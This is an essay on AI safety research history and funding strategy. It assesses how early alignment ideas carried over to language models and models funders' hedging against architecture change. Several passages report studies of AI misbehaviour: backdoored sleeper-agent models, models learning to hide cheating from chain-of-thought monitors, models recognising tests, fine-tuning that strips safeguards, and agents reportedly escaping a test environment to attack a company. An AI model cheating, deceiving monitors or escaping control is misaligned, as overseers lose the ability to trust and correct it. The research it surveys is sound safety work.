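Since 2022 Anthropic has also trained models on principles written in ordinary English, by having a model criticise and rewrite its own answers in light of them. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested what makes such training carry over to new situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

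Few early writers expected to be able to explain values to a machine in English, because they thought machines would not understand English until very late. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan was somewhat similar to this approach, since the AI was supposed to learn what friendliness meant rather than just obey a definition. There is no sign that Anthropic got the idea from him.

### Did language models refute the old argument?

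If a model can learn what people value from text and then act on it, the early warnings that AI would misunderstand people's wishes may look mistaken. Whether they were mistaken matters to funders too. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* presents the view of a researcher who supports AI safety work but thinks its classic arguments received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars they influenced.

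Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started the best-known dispute about this. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. He claims MIRI expected it to be hard to produce a function that people could use to judge reliably how good an outcome is, and hard to make an AI pursue the outcomes that function rates highly. He argues that GPT-4 can already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that people can get its judgments by asking, so MIRI should now think the whole task is easier than it previously thought.

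Yudkowsky replied that he had always been talking about how to get human values into an AI's preferences, not about whether the AI would understand them. On this view, GPT-4's good answers are unsurprising, because a dangerous AI would also know what people want.

The two sides read the same texts differently. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building and gets exactly that, in a way that kills her. Barnett takes the moral to be that a wish has to contain all the judgements the person would make. On this reading, a model with ordinary human judgement would be good enough, because an ordinary human brain contains those judgements. Yudkowsky says the essay is about human values containing too much information for any short formula to capture. He later added a note saying so, which one reader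 who reviewed Barnett's post found implausible.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote an essay about a genie that "knows but doesn't care". MIRI's defenders cite it to show that motivation was always the hard part. Barnett points out that Bensinger's genie does care about the goal its programmers wrote. It follows that goal to the letter and doesn't care what they meant, so the story is about a badly written goal.

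Nate Soares's writing supports both sides. In a 2017 talk he called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after being ordered to fill a cauldron, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. He traced the flood first to what the goal left out. He also said the critical work was both learning the right values and making sure the machine really optimises them. MIRI likewise warned in an agenda that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would not necessarily pursue them.

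Barnett has the better reading of the texts. MIRI did treat specifying values as a serious difficulty in its own right, and Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". But Yudkowsky is right that the argument never depended on an AI misunderstanding people. The mistake was mostly about timing. The reader who found Yudkowsky's note implausible recalls that people in this circle expected only a superintelligence to be able to extract human values, which would not help because the superintelligence would kill everyone. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

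Whether the task is now easier depends on how accurate a model's judgement stays when another system is optimised to score well on it. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used one scoring model as the true judge and trained a second to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the imitation. The imitation's scores kept rising, while the true judge's scores rose at first and then fell. A model that answers questions well enough may therefore still not be accurate enough to optimise against.

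In the cheating tests, a model that breaks the rules and then denies it probably understood them, which fits Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and caring. Yet the best models now cheat in about 1 percent of runs, so developers can evidently do a lot to make models care about the rules, at least on tasks people can check. When Barnett reviewed his post a year later, he regretted its careless wording but stood by its main point. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected programmers to give an AI a specific goal that it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme, whereas current language models mostly do what users mean. This is probably the strongest evidence for Premise 3, because it identifies a common assumption about how AI would work that turned out to be wrong.

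### What became of agent foundations

Logical induction has had no practical use in deep learning. The algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 can run on a real computer, but is far too slow for any interesting problem. Its main value was in proving that a reasoner could have sensible uncertainty about mathematics. It also dealt with part of the trust problem. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own methods are sound, but a logical inductor can, in a precise sense, expect its future probabilities to be better than its present ones. Nobody has extended this to a guarantee about a neural network that trains its successor.

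The closest later work comes from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Its researchers want to estimate what a neural network will do by analysing its weights, without running it on every input. Suppose two units each switch on for 10 percent of inputs. A sensible first guess is that both are on at once for 1 percent of inputs, and a good method would revise that guess when someone points out a connection between the units. Like logical induction, this work is a theory of reasonable belief about facts that would take too much computation to work out, but it starts from neural networks.

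The concepts from early safety work applied to deep learning better than the theorems did. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors, applied this style of thinking to machine learning. Training searches for a network that scores well, and it might find one that itself searches for good plans, using a goal of its own. That goal could match the training score on every training example but differ elsewhere, and a network that could recognize that it was being trained might behave well until training was over.

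This led to experiments, including one in 2024 in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had trained it in deliberately, the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it arises naturally. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda about deep learning, recommends the 2019 paper and includes the question of how to detect hidden optimisers inside networks.

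The trust problem also remains in a new form, which is whether people can rely on a system that is more capable than whatever checks it. In 2023 OpenAI researchers used small models to supervise the training of larger ones. The larger models often did better than their supervisors, though not as well as they did with correct labels. Other researchers have AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge. UK AISI points out that guarantees for debate cover most cases, not all. If a method ensures honesty 99.9 percent of the time, a million answers may still include a thousand exceptions, and in some settings one would be enough for a disaster. MIRI wanted proofs because of this kind of risk.

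The agenda's goals also include guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, rather than "theoretical proxies" such as Solomonoff inductors, ideal predictors that consider every possible computer program. Agent foundations still lacks such guarantees. In 2024, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and its agent foundations team left to continue its work elsewhere.

### Checking rules and explaining decisions

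Suwa and colleagues' 1982 rule checker went through every combination of conditions in a table. Checking a neural network raises a similar problem, with far more combinations. In many networks, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its total along unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the network is a simple linear formula that a computer can check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

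Reluplex, a program by Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), avoids most of these combinations by deciding whether a unit is on or off only when it has to. It proved facts about networks of 300 units that advise drones on how to avoid collisions, for example that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Later programs can handle larger networks, but they are still far from handling large language models. Size is one reason. Another is that the conditions in a proof have to be written as numbers, which is possible for "another aircraft is straight ahead" but which nobody can do for "this request is dangerous".

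Reluplex is based on methods for checking hardware and software and on a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities, not on work on medical expert systems, so it was mostly an independent reinvention.

Explanation has a similar history. MYCIN displayed the rules it had actually used, but a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Similarly, in AISI's cheating tests, neither asking the models nor reading their written reasoning caught all of the cheating.

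Some researchers therefore look inside the network. They train a second network to break a model's activity into thousands or millions of patterns, and try to label each one. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. An engineer who finds the pattern behind an error and weakens it does roughly what a specialist did with TEIRESIAS in 1979. But TEIRESIAS showed the specialist the actual rule, while the engineer has only a label, which is a guess and may leave a lot out. This research grew out of studies of image networks and borrows more from neuroscience than from expert systems.

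### What studies of the literature measure

Nobody has measured how much of today's safety research depends on results from before deep learning. Several teams have mapped the field. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected papers and online posts, sorted them by computer into five clusters, and identified one, "alignment foundations", as the field's historical origin. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* used citations to group papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Neither study shows whether newer work uses the older results.

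More recent studies compare AI safety with AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that the two fields are highly insular. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classed 95.4 percent of 3,555 papers as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields.

Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) comes closest to addressing whether early safety work transfers to deep learning. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025 because other safety research grew. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers at these conferences, and that total also grew considerably. These shares imply about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025.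 The conference data leave out most agent foundations work, which tends to appear in online posts and technical reports.

A proper test would start from a list of early safety works and find the deep learning papers that cite them. Reviewers would then judge whether each paper used a problem, concept, theorem or method from the early work or only mentioned it as background. They would also need to interview researchers, because citation lists can leave out ideas that researchers used and include papers they didn't use.

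Until someone does this, grades are a matter of judgement. The grades below are for how well the work applies to large language models. "Strong" means clearly present or widely used, "partial" means applicable in some cases or in an altered form, and "weak" means little more than a resemblance or a small-scale success. Methods got the lowest grades, only partly because the paradigm changed. Impact penalties worked on neural networks but still went unused, and preference training grew out of research that predates the deep learning boom.

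| Line of work | Problem | Concept | Theorem | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | partial: appears in tests, but depends on wording | strong | weak: assumes ideal agents | none |
| Badly specified goals | strong | strong | partial: loopholes exist, but training may not find them | weak |
| Side effects | strong | partial: plain-English rules resemble dont-disturb | none | weak: worked on networks in games |
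| Learning values | strong | strong | partial: limits on inferring values from behaviour | strong: preference training |
| Agent foundations | partial: trust in more capable systems | partial: hidden optimisers | weak | none |
| Rule checking and explanation | strong | partial | weak: proofs for small networks only | weak: mostly reinvented |

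## What safety research assumes about AI today

Most technical safety research now studies large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. Researchers can run experiments on the AI systems that worry them instead of guessing what kind to expect, as early safety thinkers had to. But if companies later switch to a different kind of system, methods designed for today's models may stop working.

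### Where people and money go

Fellowships that pair newcomers with experienced researchers give an early view of what the field will work on. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

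A project's theme does not show how much it depends on one architecture. SPAR (2026) lists 137 projects for the spring. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, plan to detect deception from an agent's internal activity and interrupt it. SPAR tags the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour). It needs a network whose activity researchers can record and interpret. Another project, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be just as useful whatever kind of AI prevailed.

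Even PIBBSS, a fellowship set up to bring ideas from biology and the social sciences into AI safety, has moved towards work on current systems. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* reports more work on present-day machine learning than in 2023. It also describes as a success one fellow's move from mathematical foundations to research on how a network's structure develops during training.

The evidence from papers is rather different from the evidence from grants. In the searches behind *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The total number of safety papers rose from 351 to 3,813, so interpretability's share went from about 20 percent to about 17 percent. The two counts come from different searches, so the small fall means little, but interpretability seems to have grown with the field rather than come to dominate it.

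Of the $764 million in grants that the dataset itemises, about $1 million went to interpretability and $96.7 million to evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. The gap is most likely because AI companies pay for much of the interpretability research themselves. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Evaluations depend less on architecture than interpretability does because they test behaviour, but current ones mostly suit systems that read and write text.

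These figures don't show what share of the money goes to research that assumes language models. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of safety grants drawn from public sources, would be a good place to start, but someone would probably have to read each project's description and judge what the project assumes.

Coefficient Giving, which provides most safety philanthropy, has been fairly open about its assumptions. In 2025, while still called Open Philanthropy, it offered about $40 million for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) predicted that the most capable systems yet would come from "the same steady progress" as in recent years, without spectacular breakthroughs. Most of the 21 research directions in the accompanying guide concerned language models, but Open Philanthropy also invited work on theory and on more transparent architectures.

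Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. If they directed the roughly $550 million counted for 2025, each was responsible for $9 million to $18 million on average. So few people could easily share their advisers' mistakes about what comes next in AI, even if they don't copy one another.

### How the architecture could change

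One possible change is to let models reason without text. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, adds the word to what it has written, and starts again from there. In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published a design that skips the word and feeds the internal state back into the network. A choice among 100,000 words can carry at most about 17 bits of information. An internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits, although a network would not use all of them. Such models are harder to train, because engineers can process all the words of a written text at once but have to compute a chain of internal states one after another.

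Models could also keep learning after release. Companies normally freeze a model's weights before customers use it, and an agent that appears to remember last week's work is usually reading notes it saved. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a language model write its own training examples from new information and update its weights on them. It learned the new material but tended to forget earlier material, which is an old problem with neural networks.

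World models, which predict how a situation will change, are a bigger departure. In June 2025 Meta trained one on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. To move a robot arm, the system predicts the results of many possible actions and selects those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, it succeeded in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time. This was a good result for robotics, but the system was still far from being able to prove theorems or write software.

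Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher, expects the AI systems that matter most to learn more like a brain does. In his account, most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life. A much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives such as hunger, pain and some social feelings, which steer the learning. Engineers could copy this general method without copying any particular brain. Such an AI would learn continually from its own experience, and its motives would depend heavily on what its designers put in place of the inborn drives.

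Byrnes argues that language models behave in fairly human ways largely because they imitate human text, and that a brain-like learner would not get this benefit. He also thinks such a system could go from unimpressive to superhuman quickly and with modest computing power, which would leave little time to adapt safety methods. His main evidence is that human brains don't need data centres. This shows that an efficient design exists, but not that engineers are close to finding it.

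The change may also come gradually. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an anonymous grantmaker expects AI trained mostly to imitate text to give way to AI trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning and continuous learning. Companies already use reinforcement learning heavily on language models. Systems could therefore lose, one by one, the features that safety methods rely on and still be called "language models".

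### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can check this text for signs of misbehavior. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of the cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 percent. When the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that revealed the cheating, it often continued to cheat but no longer wrote about it.

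Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies, UK AISI and elsewhere, argued in July 2025 that this kind of monitoring was a valuable but fragile opportunity. Such monitoring works partly because of how transformers are built. Each new word requires one pass through the network's layers, so a model with 80 layers can do at most about 80 sequential steps before it must produce a word. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least 13 passes. The model can carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next only by writing something down, so on hard problems some of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

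A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, or not even in plain English. Training that rewards only correct answers does not specifically encourage readable reasoning. If training also scores the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever scores well. Models designed to reason without text would not need to write their reasoning down.

Monitoring models' written reasoning has already become less reliable without a change of architecture. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both companies still find written reasoning useful enough to measure, but a funder who assumes this method will stay reliable until a new paradigm arrives would be too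 optimistic.

A model that kept learning after release might still write out its reasoning, but the style of that reasoning could drift as the model learned which kinds of writing led to corrections. World models and brain-like learners might not produce any text. Engineers could perhaps turn a world model's predictions into pictures to inspect them, but they would need new tools.

### Looking inside the network

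Interpretability tools depend on a model's architecture to varying degrees. Some trace attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one, so they don't work on networks without it. Others need only a list of numbers that represents the network's internal activity. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested several methods developed for transformers on two language models that instead pass a running summary from word to word. Most worked with little or no modification.

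This is encouraging, though both models had learned from text in much the same way as a transformer does. A method that works on a new architecture can still fail on a system trained on video or physical experience, because researchers would have to work out again what the system's internal patterns mean.

Continual learning creates a different problem, because it can change the internal patterns that safety tools are built to detect. One of the simplest tools, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state. Researchers choose the weights so that this score is high when, for example, the model is deceiving someone. Geometrically, the score measures how far the state extends in one direction. Suppose deception produces a score of 10, and an alarm goes off above 7. If further learning rotates the pattern for deception by 60 degrees, the score falls to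 5, since the cosine of 60° is 0.5. The alarm no longer goes off, even though the model is deceiving people exactly as before. Researchers would have to keep recalibrating the probe with new examples of deception that they had identified in some other way.

If models reasoned without text, interpretability would matter more, which is one of Lindsey's reasons for inspecting their internal activity directly. Some evidence suggests that this can reveal things ordinary tests miss. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed the model recognising that it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1 percent of real traffic. Good behaviour on those benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in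 real use than it appears.

### Training on written principles

Training a model on principles in ordinary English requires the model to understand English and to apply the principles in situations its training did not cover. Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice showed that a model can do this, but Lindsey says alignment training often generalises poorly, with attempts to shape Claude's character changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The method is therefore uncertain even for the systems best suited to it.

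One kind of training against deception also relies on written reasoning. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to consult written rules against deception before acting. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, hidden actions became about 30 times rarer but did not disappear. A model that reasoned without text could perhaps learn the same rules, but researchers could not read its reasoning to check whether it was applying them or had merely recognised a test.

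A model that kept learning after release might lose the principles it was trained to follow. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on just ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Further training on harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. A developer who controls the training can mix in safety examples or test the model again, but this is harder if thousands of copies are each learning from different customers.

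Engineers building a world model would need to turn principles into a formula that scores predicted outcomes. Those building a brain-like learner would need to find rewards that lead it to care about people. Both tasks resemble the problems that safety researchers studied before 2016. An impact penalty, for example, suits a system that predicts the results of its actions and scores them. Some early work that went unused with language models could become useful again.

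Other safeguards would carry over more easily. Limiting which files an agent can open, or requiring a person to approve a payment, does not depend on how the agent reasons, unless it is clever enough to get round the restriction. Behavioural tests should also work on any system, although researchers would have to repeat them for one that kept learning. These forecasts are largely educated guesses:

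| Method | If models reason without text | If models keep learning | If world models or brain-like learners take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | fails | works, but the writing may drift | fails, unless the system also writes |
| Interpretability | matters more, and many tools still work | needs frequent recalibration | some tools work, but patterns need new labels |
| Written principles | may work, but harder to verify | may wear off | need translating into scores or rewards |
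| Behavioural tests | work | need repeating | need new tasks |
| Limits on access | work | work | work |

### Do incentives discourage ambitious work?

The anonymous grantmaker believes that funders put large sums into prestigious projects that are easy to explain, while many of the best cheap opportunities go unfunded. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* says evaluations get far too much investment, because they can warn of a misaligned superintelligence but can't fix it. It gives priority to theory that might hold for systems far more capable than people. The grantmaker's own grants are mostly under $50,000, so this complaint comes from someone at the edge of the field who sees many projects that larger funders turn down. The complaint is hard to check because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

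Researchers have reasons to prefer work on current models. An experiment on a language model can produce a paper within months and may lead to a job at an AI company. Theory about a system that doesn't exist can take years, and reviewers may not agree on what counts as success.

However, interpretability doesn't fit the complaint very well. Its original aim of reverse-engineering whole neural networks was extremely ambitious, yet it attracted hundreds of papers a year and well-known teams at the leading companies. A common reply is that this programme drew too many people, not too few. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding patterns inside a network, did worse than simple probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests.

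Later that year the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that directly block a good outcome from advanced AI, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it now judges methods by how well they do on testable tasks with today's models. Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey writes that it used to aim for a full account of how networks work and now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

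Two leading interpretability teams moved towards near-term work after trying the ambitious version, which suggests that they were responding to evidence. But both belong to companies that need help with their next release, so incentives may also have encouraged the move. The shift ties interpretability more closely to current architectures, because a good detector for one model's misbehaviour may not work on later models, while a full theory of how networks learn might have applied to many designs.

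Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has started asking for more ambition. Its September 2026 call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, seeks people who could take on critical problems "that no one owns". An ambitious project can still assume language models, so the call alone does not make the field less dependent on them.

### Safety money and AI share prices

Much of the money expected for safety research will come from people who got rich from AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimates that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This projection covers all causes, not just AI safety, and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, which Anthropic has since done.

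Stan sees a conflict of interest in this, because independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues more broadly that the movement behind much safety philanthropy has grown too close to AI companies. Neither point shows that a particular grant was biased, but donors whose fortunes depend on language models may well find it natural to assume that language models will remain the dominant AI paradigm.

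A fall in share prices would be a more direct threat. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of the roughly five commenters had got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and would have guessed higher. This is a weak forecast, but the chance is high enough for a funder to take seriously.

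Chen suspects that exposure to AI shares goes well beyond AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. It probably includes Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Suppose a group of funders could give $1 billion a year, and 60 percent of that depended on AI shares. If those shares fell 80 percent, the funders could still give the other $400 million plus $120 million from the shares, or $520 million in total. If 90 percent depended on AI shares, they could give only $280 million.

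This is particularly awkward for a field that depends on one architecture. If language models reach a limit or a rival design overtakes them, the companies that pay for safety research could fail just when researchers need money to develop new methods, and funders have prepared least for that situation.

One of Chen's commenters suggests that this may not matter, because funding would be worth much less in such a world. That is convincing if a crash means that dangerous AI is further away, since researchers would have more time, but less so if a rival architecture caused the crash, because the danger might then be closer. A crash could also have a non-technical cause. Chen mentions that the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. The architecture would then stay the same, but safety researchers would have less money to study it.

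### Why researchers concentrate on language models

The best reason for safety research to focus on language-model agents today is that they are by far the most capable AI systems anyone has built, and they already cause harm. They found the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and they broke out of a test environment and attacked a real company. Researchers who study them can observe deception, cheating and destructive mistakes directly and check whether a remedy works. Researchers working on ideal agents in 2013 had nothing comparable to test their ideas on, which is partly why Open Philanthropy's reviewers found that work's progress so hard to judge.

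Another reason is that there may be little time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. ChatGPT was released about five years after the transformer was first published. At that pace, a design published today would reach the public in 2031, four years after the forecast date. If the forecast is right, the first AI systems able to do research on their own will almost certainly descend from current models, and safety work on another architecture would come too late to help with them.

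The forecast is also a reason to worry about what comes after language models. AI systems that do AI research would presumably look for better architectures, and might find one in months instead of years. Language models could then lose their dominance soon after the point at which their safety matters most. This is still a reason to make the first of these AI researchers trustworthy, because people would have to rely on them for much of the safety work on whatever came next.

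Relying on AI for that work would be risky. The best models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, but testers could find out whether a model had cheated on those tasks. Flaws in an argument that a new kind of AI is safe could be much harder to detect, particularly if the system that produced the argument no longer wrote out its reasoning.

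## How a funder could hedge against a change of architecture

Premise 4 is that a hedged portfolio would serve safety research better than a bet on one architecture. Whether this is true depends mainly on how much of the work on one architecture would still be useful for another, as a short calculation shows.

### When hedging pays

A funder has 100 units of money for safety research. With probability p = 0.8, the AI systems that matter most will have architecture A, such as descendants of today's language models. Otherwise they will have architecture B. The funder spends x units on A and the rest on B, and a share t of the work on each architecture is also useful for the other. The amount of useful work is then

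if A prevails: x + t(100 − x)

if B prevails: (100 − x) + tx

The first few units of useful work probably matter more than the last few, so the calculation sets value equal to the logarithm of useful work. Every doubling then adds the same value, whether from 10 units to 20 or from 40 to 80.

Moving one unit of money from B to A adds 1 − t units of useful work if A prevails and removes 1 − t units if B does. With logarithmic value, an extra unit of useful work is worth 1 divided by the amount already there. The best split is where the expected gain equals the expected loss:

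p / (useful work if A prevails) = (1 − p) / (useful work if B prevails)

The two amounts of useful work should therefore be in the ratio p to 1 − p, which here is 4 to 1. They always add up to 100(1 + t), so

x = 100 × (p(1 + t) − t) / (1 − t)

Without any transfer, this gives 80 units to A and 20 to B. If the funder spends everything on A, the useful work is 100 if A prevails and 100t if B does. When t = 0.25, or (1 − p)/p in general, these amounts are already in the ratio of 4 to 1. At or above this value of t, the funder should spend nothing on B.

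| Transfer (t) | Best split, A / B | Useful work if A prevails | Useful work if B prevails | Gain over spending everything on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 80 | 20 | unlimited |
| 0.05 | 83 / 17 | 84 | 21 | like a 16% larger budget |
| 0.1 | 87 / 13 | 88 | 22 | like a 6% larger budget |
| 0.2 | 95 / 5 | 96 | 24 | like a 0.4% larger budget |
| 0.25 | 100 / 0 | 100 | 25 | none |

The gain in the top row is unlimited only because the logarithm of zero useful work is negative infinity. But hedging is still worth much more at 5 percent transfer than at 20 percent, so the decision depends on how much work has transferred in the past. In the move to deep learning, problems and concepts from early safety work carried over much better than methods did. A funder therefore has little reason to hedge its conceptual work and more reason to hedge its work on methods.

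The next change may be milder than the last, since world models and continual learners are still neural networks. Transfer also varies among today's methods, and may be close to zero for reading a model's written reasoning and close to one for limits on what an agent can access. If a field spent 30 percent of its money on safeguards that carry over completely and 70 percent on methods that do not carry over at all, its average transfer would be 0.3, above the threshold. The cheapest hedge may be to fund more work that carries over, without betting on a rival architecture.

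The result also depends on how bad it would be to have little useful work. If value is the square root of useful work, going from 10 units to 20 is worth half as much as going from 40 to 80. The ideal ratio of useful work becomes p² to (1 − p)², or 16 to 1. The best split without transfer is about 94 to 6, and the threshold falls to 1/16, or about 6 percent. So two funders who agree about p and t could still disagree about hedging. The logarithm suits a funder who thinks a small amount of preparation could prevent a disaster.

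### What the calculation leaves out

A funder can hold money back until it knows which architecture is winning. Suppose it spends 60 units on A now and reserves 40, and money spent later is half as useful because researchers have less time. The useful work is 60 + 20 = 80 if A prevails and 20 if B does, the same as with the 80/20 split. So if research on one architecture doesn't transfer to the other, a reserve beats early grants for B when late money keeps more than half its usefulness and the winner becomes clear in time. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

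Short timelines weaken the case for hedging, because they leave less time for the architecture to change. The threshold is only 3 percent when p is 0.97, but 67 percent for a funder who expects a longer wait and puts p at 0.6.

A funder who is unsure about p should base the split on its average estimate. If two equally trusted advisers put p at 95 and 65 percent, the funder should choose the same split as one who is sure that p is 80 percent. The disagreement does matter if the funder can learn something that would settle it, which is a reason to make small exploratory grants or wait.

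Research groups also have a minimum size. Thirteen percent of a $1 million fund might pay for one researcher, while 13 percent of $100 million could support several teams. But the best split applies to the whole field's money, so a small fund does not need to balance its own grants. Suppose other funders have spent $900 million on A and nothing on B, and a new fund has $100 million. At 10 percent transfer, about $133 million of the field's $1 billion should go to B, so the new fund should put everything there.

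### Broad calls for proposals

A funder that doesn't know where good ideas will come from can invite proposals from many fields. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this in July 2025 with the Alignment Project, which governments, companies and foundations support. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 applications and chose 60, which share about £27 million. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

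The call attracted people from outside the usual safety organisations. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, and are studying, among other things, whether a system that deliberately forgets some things would behave better. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a method of training neural networks. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict.

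There is less evidence that the call widened the range of architectures studied. The Stanford project will test a change to the attention mechanism in transformers, and most questions in UK AISI's agenda on learning theory concern networks like today's. Some of those questions would still matter if architectures changed, such as how fast a model forgets safety constraints when it keeps learning. But few would suit a researcher whose work assumes a very different architecture.

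Broad calls also tend to be temporary. The institute said when it announced the grants that applications for another round would open in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants, so an economist who moved into safety research for one grant can't count on another.

The form of a grant can narrow research too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service, to support safety research on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). The credits are useful for studying whether safeguards survive further training, but researchers can't spend them on salaries or on a different kind of AI system.

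Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind is broad in another way, because the funder is looking for founders instead of research proposals. It is using talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient Giving compares the institutions it wants with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Organisations like these could be useful whatever kind of AI prevails, but Coefficient Giving does not ask founders in its call to prepare for a change of architecture.

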